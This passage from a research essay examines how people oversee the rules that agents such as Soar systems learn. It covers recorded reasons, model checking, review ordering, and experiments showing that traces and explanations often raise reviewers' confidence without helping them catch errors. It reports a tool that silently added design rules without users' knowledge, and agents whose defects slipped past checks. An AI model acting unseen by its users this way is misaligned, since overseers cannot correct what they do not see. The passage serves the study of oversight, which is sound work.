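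XPLAIN starts with facts and general methods. One fact is that high calcium and low potassium, like digitalis, each make the heart more likely to develop a dangerous rhythm. One method is to check for any condition that adds to a drug's dangers and reduce the dose if the patient has it. XPLAIN applies this method to the facts to produce one check for calcium and another for potassium, and it records the steps. When a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN uses that record to give an answer that includes the effect on the heart.

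Writing the reasons down exposed a mistake in the old adviser. It had treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, and had cut their dose by a third. The new method required each condition's effect on the heart to add to the drug's effect, and myxedema didn't fit. The developers went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the drug leaves the body. A reduced dose was still plausible, which probably made the error harder to notice from the program's advice alone.

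This is a single case, and the developers found the error while building the system, not while reviewing finished rules. Still, it shows how a recorded reason can help with the second question. The rule "reduce the dose for myxedema" sounds plausible on its own, but the reason "myxedema adds to the drug's effect on the heart" gives someone a specific claim to look up.

A Soar designer could get part of this benefit by writing a comment beside each original rule. But Swartout points out that someone can change the code without changing such an explanation, so that the two no longer match. XPLAIN avoids this by generating the code from the reasons. Swartout thinks working backwards from finished code to the reasons would be harder, because it would take about as much knowledge of the subject and leave several possible interpretations.

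XPLAIN can trace a rule further back, but the trace still ends at things it can't explain. One is the requirement that effects add up, which Swartout acknowledges is a medical matter. If people write a part by hand, XPLAIN can only translate it into English. The developer also has to supply numerical weights when XPLAIN needs them. In one example, XPLAIN multiplies the dose by 0.8 because of high calcium. A doctor could learn why the dose falls, but perhaps not why it falls by a fifth.

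### Good histories and bad effects

The third question is whether the rule's effects are acceptable, and here origin is weak evidence in both directions.

A rule based on sound reasons can still fail when conditions change. Clancey recounts how a fungal meningitis from California's San Joaquin Valley unexpectedly appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Until then, patients had caught it by travelling to the valley, but unusual winds had carried the organisms to the city. A rule that checked for recent travel would have been medically sound but would have missed these patients.

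Rules that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose the door robot works in a laboratory with an airlock, where at least one of the two doors must always be closed. It learns to open the inner door when it has a delivery for the laboratory, and to open the outer door when someone is waiting outside. These rules are dangerous only when a delivery and a visitor arrive at the same time, because the robot then opens both doors. In each episode it learned from, the other door was closed, and none of the original rules tested for this. Each trace is accurate, and every premise in it is true. The repeated-reasoning test doesn't reveal the problem either, since the original rules would also open both doors.

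Sometimes the effect is merely undesirable. Swartout imagines the digitalis adviser recommending at 11 p.m. that a patient take the next dose in three hours. The justification for the dose may be sound, but it includes nothing about sleep. Following the recommendation exactly would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m., even though a few hours either way make little difference with this drug.

Conversely, a rule can be useful even if its explanation is wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey reports that biologists have discredited this explanation, yet the sign is still useful. Similarly, Eurisko derived a sensible rule about weapons from a mistaken account of why its ships lost. A bad origin is therefore a good reason to test a rule, but not enough reason to delete it.

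### Checking the effects directly

Another approach is to state which effects are unacceptable and check whether the agent can produce them. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) did this for a Soar agent that acts as a copilot on short city flights. The agent warns the pilot when a position sensor seems unreliable and suggests other landing sites if the first is blocked, but the pilot makes the final decision.

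The researchers wrote a program that translates Soar rules into the language of nuXmv, a model checker, which searches a system's possible behaviour for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated requirement. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the landing scenario, with some runs as long as 140 steps. One requirement, which nuXmv verified, was that the agent must not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

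The whole process, which also included simulated flights and a formal model of the pilot and agent as a team, exposed nine errors, five of them in the agent's design. In one, a rule covered throttle values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle went past its maximum. In another, the agent recommended switching to a different sensor without checking that the new one was reliable. The verified requirement about the pilot's agreement didn't cover the sensor's reliability, and the researchers noticed the error only when they compared the agent with a more detailed set of requirements. A proof therefore covers only the effects that people thought to rule out.

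The proof also depends on the translation and on assumptions about the aircraft. One wrongly declared variable made nuXmv accept requirements it should have rejected. Without a description of how the aircraft behaves, nuXmv reported impossible failures, such as a plane that stayed on the ground at full throttle.

The verification didn't need a record of the rules' origin, and it could catch a combination like the two airlock doors if someone stated the requirement. But people had written all the copilot's rules, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues left learning agents for future work. Each new chunk changes the agent, so an earlier proof may no longer apply. An overseer could let the agent learn in a simulator, turn learning off, and then verify the rules it ended up with.

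Later projects address learning. Neogi (2025) describes a Soar-based design that learns pilots' preferences, and calls safety and reliability significant challenges for such systems. Soar's publication list also includes a 2025 paper by Ganeriwala and colleagues on formal verification and human interaction for a learning agent.

### Choosing which rules to read

If a reviewer spent ten minutes checking each rule and its trace, the newer subtraction agent's 8 rules would take 80 minutes, while the older agent's 1,263 would take more than five working weeks. Many agents do less familiar tasks than subtraction, and their rules would probably take longer to understand.

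Some early explanation systems tried to shorten their explanations by hiding detail. Southwick describes one, TEIRESIAS, that let users leave out rules based on the rules' certainty, on the assumption that highly certain rules were common knowledge. Another, BLAH, showed the reasoning only to a chosen depth. These filters suit a user who wants a short answer, but they are risky for an overseer because the agent may be completely certain of a false premise, and the important step may be near the bottom of the trace.

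Reviewers can choose a better reading order by first considering what each rule could do. A chunk that moves a gripper or orders a drug deserves attention before one that cleans up working memory. Next come the chunks that Soar flags for a repair or for a test of a missing substate fact, and the agent-wide statistics show whether there are any. Chunks that many others build on also deserve an early look. Reviewers can save more time by grouping chunks that share an original rule, because they then need to check that rule only once.

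A random sample of the rest gives some idea of what this ordering missed, but even a large sample can leave out every faulty rule. If 11 of the older subtraction agent's 1,263 rules were faulty, a reviewer who read 300 at random would miss all 11 about one time in twenty, which may be acceptable for arithmetic but not for a robot that could hit someone when it opens a door.

The remaining option is to have fewer rules to review by limiting where the agent learns. Soar's manual notes that designers of real-world agents may not want them to learn in certain parts of their work. A designer can write rules that mark the states where learning is or isn't allowed. The manual describes this control as an aid to debugging and practical development, not as part of the theory of Soar. For example, a designer could let the door robot learn routes but have it reason afresh each time about whether to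 open a door. The robot would be slower at doors but would check for people every time.

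## Experiments on whether reasons and traces help people judge

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers shown learned rules with their records of origin keep or delete different rules from reviewers shown the same rules alone. In the trials of Debrief and VISTA, people judged an agent's behaviour, not whether to keep or delete one of its rules. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other tasks, such as debugging programs, taking advice from expert systems and, most recently, checking what AI agents have done.

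A record might help a reviewer find a fault, raise the reviewer's trust in the system, or lead to a better decision. It can do one of these without the others, so it matters which of them each experiment measured.

### People who saw learned rules

The closest match is an experiment in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018). Participants chose the more plausible-seeming rule from pairs that a program had learned from data about films. Some also saw how many good and bad examples each rule covered. Those counts show a rule's confidence (how often it is right when it applies) and its support (how many examples it is based on).

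People who saw the counts preferred rules with higher confidence and largely or entirely ignored support. They would presumably have favoured a rule that was right 9 times out of 10 over one that was right 850 times out of 1,000, although ten cases are weak evidence. Example counts record very little about a rule's origin, and finding a rule plausible is different from deciding to keep it. Still, the result suggests reviewers may not discount a rule enough when its record shows it came from a single episode.

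*Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) describes a tutoring system that used learned rules to decide which hints to give a student. One tab in its explanations described, in general terms, the data and the process behind the rules. The researchers left out how the program extracted the rules because they thought the details were too complicated. They compared students who had the explanations with students who did not, but measured only how the students perceived the hints and how much they learned. The tab was also only one part of the explanations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing where the rules came from.

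Sometimes people don't know that there are rules to review. *Maru* (2026) presents a tool that generates user interfaces and stores design rules as people work with it. The tool added about 24 rules of its own each time it generated an interface, without the users' knowledge, and it never removed old ones. The two participants with the most rules, 194 and 198, had the lowest approval rates, 33 and 50 percent. The accumulated rules may have made the interfaces worse. But dissatisfaction could also have increased the number of rules, since the tool stored more rules whenever users asked for changes, and dissatisfied users probably asked for more changes.

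Other recent systems record origins carefully but don't need a person to act on them. In *Holding a Steady Course* (2026), each claim in a learned skill cites the checks and actions that support it, and a fixed program decides whether to accept the skill. *SkillWiki* (2026) lets users browse a graph of each skill's sources, tests and earlier versions. Users can override the system's decisions, but by default software agents can propose, review and release changes by themselves.

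### Tracing a fault that someone has noticed

The strongest results in favour of traces come from debugging. Ko and Myers built the Whyline, a tool that lets a programmer select a question about a program's output and work backwards to the causes. This is close to what a reviewer does when following a Soar trace from a result to the facts behind it. In their experiment, two groups looked for the causes of the same two bugs, which had been reported in an open-source project. One group used the Whyline and the other used a breakpoint debugger, which pauses a program at chosen lines. The Whyline users succeeded about three times as often and worked about twice as fast.

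Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, found a similar benefit for a program that learns. Their system sorted messages by topic, explained each prediction, and let users correct it by changing the explanation. Participants understood this system better than an ordinary one and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

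In both experiments, people could tell that something was wrong. The bug reports described a failure, and a person can recognise a hockey message filed under baseball. An overseer who opens the record of the door chunk has no such sign unless the robot has already opened a door on someone, in which case the trace should help a great deal in finding out why. Otherwise, the overseer has to suspect the chunk first, and neither experiment tested whether a trace makes people suspicious.

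Recorded design reasons also help with only some questions. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (Sutcliffe and Ryan, 1997) describes a study by Karsenty of designers reusing an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem. Documents setting out the solution and the reasons for it answered 41 percent of the designers' questions, such as why the earlier team had made a decision and what else it could have chosen. The unanswered 59 percent included questions about how the device worked.

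PRODIGY's derivations would mostly help a reviewer answer questions about reasons and alternatives, while Soar's traces would mostly help with questions about how something works. A reviewer with only one of these records could therefore expect many questions to go unanswered.

Sutcliffe and Ryan also show how much work it takes people to write such records by hand. They taught about twelve software designers a notation for options and criteria, then asked them to use it on a safety device for a gas jet. Almost a third of the discussion was about the notation. Eight months later, none of the designers who replied had used it again, though most blamed a lack of opportunity. Soar and PRODIGY spare people this work by writing their records automatically.

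### Explanations that win acceptance

Researchers studying expert systems often measured whether explanations made people more willing to follow advice. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated system that diagnosed problems in accounts. The system could offer a trace of its reasoning, a justification for it, or an account of its overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

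The auditors' preference for justifications makes sense, since Clancey found that MYCIN lacked them. But the experiment measured acceptance, and a reviewer also needs to reject bad rules. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to other fields where nobody can readily check whether a decision is right. In such fields, a persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion is especially hard to catch. *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008) also studied what affected trust, among test users of CALO, an assistant that adapts to its user.

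In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who saw only its estimates.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) later found related problems with written explanations. The explanations led participants to rely more on an AI system's predictions, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and the accuracy of participants' decisions hardly changed.

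*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made judgements about tutoring with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the rate of overreliance was 0.66 for tutors and 0.76 for online participants. With written reasoning, the rates were 0.75 and 0.80, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect on overreliance. The written reasoning may therefore have weakened the benefit of the tutors' expertise, although they kept an advantage when they saw highlighting and reasoning together.

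*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment on hiring decisions, and its title states the main result. The same could happen to an overseer who has relevant knowledge, such as that people walk through a particular door, but reads a trace before thinking about what it might lack.

### Reasoning traces beside right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation at once. They recruited 125 people who had finished secondary school and gave each eight hard problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

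| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and the same share of wrong ones, so the trace improved their judgement overall without helping them catch errors. This is a milder conclusion than the paper's own, which is that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Only the arguments for and against noticeably reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, from 54 to 47 percent. Each group made about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so the difference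 is roughly seven judgements and could easily be chance.

The trace's effect also depended on what people already knew. Among participants who said they knew the answer, those who saw no explanation judged correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who saw the trace. Among participants who couldn't solve the problem, the trace raised accuracy from 47 to 59 percent. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that a trace may be more useful to newcomers than to experts.

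Participants were poor judges of which explanation described the answer's real origin. In 83 percent of cases, they rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57 percent for the trace. Yet a different model had written the argument after the answer existed. A reviewer's sense of understanding where a rule came from is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is accurate.

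A language model's reasoning trace is text it produces before its answer, and may not show what determined that answer. A Soar trace is a more reliable account of where a rule came from, but readers may still treat an orderly trace as a sign that the conclusion is right.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, looked at which faults people notice in an explanation. They showed each of 800 online participants one AI-written chain of reasoning about a moral situation, then asked whether it contained an error. Some chains were sound, and the researchers had altered the rest in one of three ways:

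| Chain of reasoning | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No known error | 15.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |

People reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound chains, so some of those who flagged a missing step were probably guessing. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the models' unaltered reasoning. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, and trust in the system closely tracked agreement with its verdict.

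The door chunk has this kind of fault, because it lacks the check for hazards. A trace that accurately shows five or ten firings gives a reader plenty to check, but the reader still has to notice what is missing. Soar's warning about a missing substate fact may be more useful here than the rest of the record, because it points out an omission. The participants judged single explanations of moral questions, so the exact rates may not apply to people trained to read rules.

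### Checking the work of AI agents

The newest experiments are closest to an overseer's job because participants review actions as well as answers. They suggest that the debugging results and the warnings about overreliance both hold for agents, since the right aid can speed up the search for an error but people who miss it may become more confident.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve employees of a technology company. In the first, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had not found the price for a child and had estimated it, which only three participants noticed.

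In the second study, participants reviewed finished tasks with different summaries of the agent's trace. They correctly judged 39 percent of the wrong outputs when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong output often said that the process had seemed reasonable.

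The third study compared the ordinary trace with an interface that added requirements, assumptions, highlights and links:

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to reject a wrong output correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With twelve participants, the difference in correct judgements could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the interface contributed to it by putting a green tick beside every requirement that the trace recorded as met, even if the agent had not met it. A reviewer could misread a clean statistics screen in Soar's explainer in the same way.

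Every participant in this study thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One noted that they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete. People reviewing Soar's traces face the same limit, because the rule that would have marked the hazard never fired and so isn't in the trace.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people find faults when nothing draws attention to them. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it contained a defect but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

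Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Several other findings bear on how an overseer should work:

- **Time.** People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of the extra time may have gone into making the repair.
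- **Skill.** Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.
- **Recent failures.** When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, people caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11.

The last result rests on few cases, but it suggests that vigilance fades quickly, so an overseer who reads a long run of sound rules may be badly prepared for the faulty one. People who caught one silent defect and missed the other tended to report having checked more thoroughly on the task where they caught it, but their confidence in the finished code did not indicate whether they had caught the defect.

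The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows that access to the code, time to test it and a warning about the checks were often not enough. They did not vary how much of the agent's reasoning people saw, so the experiment can't show whether a trace would have helped.

Outside the laboratory, people may check even less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers who oversaw agents with spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. Extra material can also make oversight harder. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent's written plan on one side of a screen and its actions on the other, and eight described switching between the two and often missing actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns designers that each new oversight aid involves trade-offs between how well users understand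 the system and how much work they have to do.

### An experiment with learned rules

A direct test could use a simulated delivery robot built in Soar. Researchers would let it learn a large pool of rules, add faults where necessary by changing the robot's original rules or its surroundings, and save the trace behind every chunk. They would need rules of several kinds:

| Kind of rule | Example | Best decision | What the record offers |
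|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and ordinary | Use the lift for a heavy parcel | Keep | Confirmation |
| Sound but odd | Don't take parcels upstairs when the lobby light is off | Keep | The reason: the light shows that reception has closed, so nobody can sign |
| Overgeneral | Open a door without checking for people | Narrow | A warning about a missing fact |
| Outdated | Go through the east door to reach a kitchen that has moved | Delete | The recalled fact about the kitchen |
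| Accurate but harmful | Open one airlock door without checking the other | Narrow | Nothing that points to the danger |

The researchers would determine the best decisions beforehand by running the robot with and without each rule in many situations. They would also have to agree on which effects were unacceptable, because they can't determine that by simulation.

Reviewers would learn to read Soar rules, pass a short test, and be randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group would see only the rules. The second would also see each rule's trace and statistics. The third would see each rule with a fluent explanation that a language model had written from the rule alone. If the second and third groups did equally well, the benefit would come from having any plausible explanation rather than from the record of the rule's origin.

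Each reviewer would judge 24 rules, 6 of them faulty, without knowing how many faults to expect. For half the rules, the reviewer could also test situations in the simulator. This would show whether a trace helps people choose better tests or merely replaces testing. Every reviewer would have two hours, so time spent on a trace would leave less for anything else. The rules would appear in random order, because a recent fault can make people more alert.

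The experiment would record the outcomes separately:

1. To measure fault-finding, reviewers would describe what was wrong with a rule and when it would cause trouble.
2. To measure trust, they would rate their confidence in each decision and in the robot as a whole.
3. To measure the decision, they would keep, narrow or delete each rule. The researchers would then apply those choices to a copy of the robot, turn learning off so that it couldn't relearn a deleted rule, and run it in new situations. They would count collisions and other harm, as well as time lost because a reviewer had removed a useful rule.

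Experiments need to score missed errors separately from doubts about sound work, because a reviewer who deleted everything would miss no errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a separate rate for each when people judged AI-written plans and drafts.

The study would have to be much larger than most of those above. Suppose reviewers catch 40 percent of the faulty rules without a trace, about the rate for silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and a trace raises that to 55 percent. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at a 5 percent significance threshold, the researchers would need about 170 judgements of faulty rules in each group if every judgement were independent. But one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.2 and each person judges six faulty rules,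 the number doubles to 340, which requires 57 reviewers per group. Each reviewer should also see a different selection from the pool, because some faults will be much easier to find than others. Among the coding tasks, the share of silent defects that people resolved ranged from 8 to 75 percent.

Before collecting data, the researchers should commit to comparing how many of the airlock rules reviewers keep with and without traces. These rules have accurate traces, true premises and no warnings. If reviewers with traces kept more of them, they would be taking false assurance from the traces about the rules' effects, even if the traces helped with the overgeneral and outdated rules. A later version could add a fourth group that also sees which options the robot rejected and why, as in a PRODIGY derivation.
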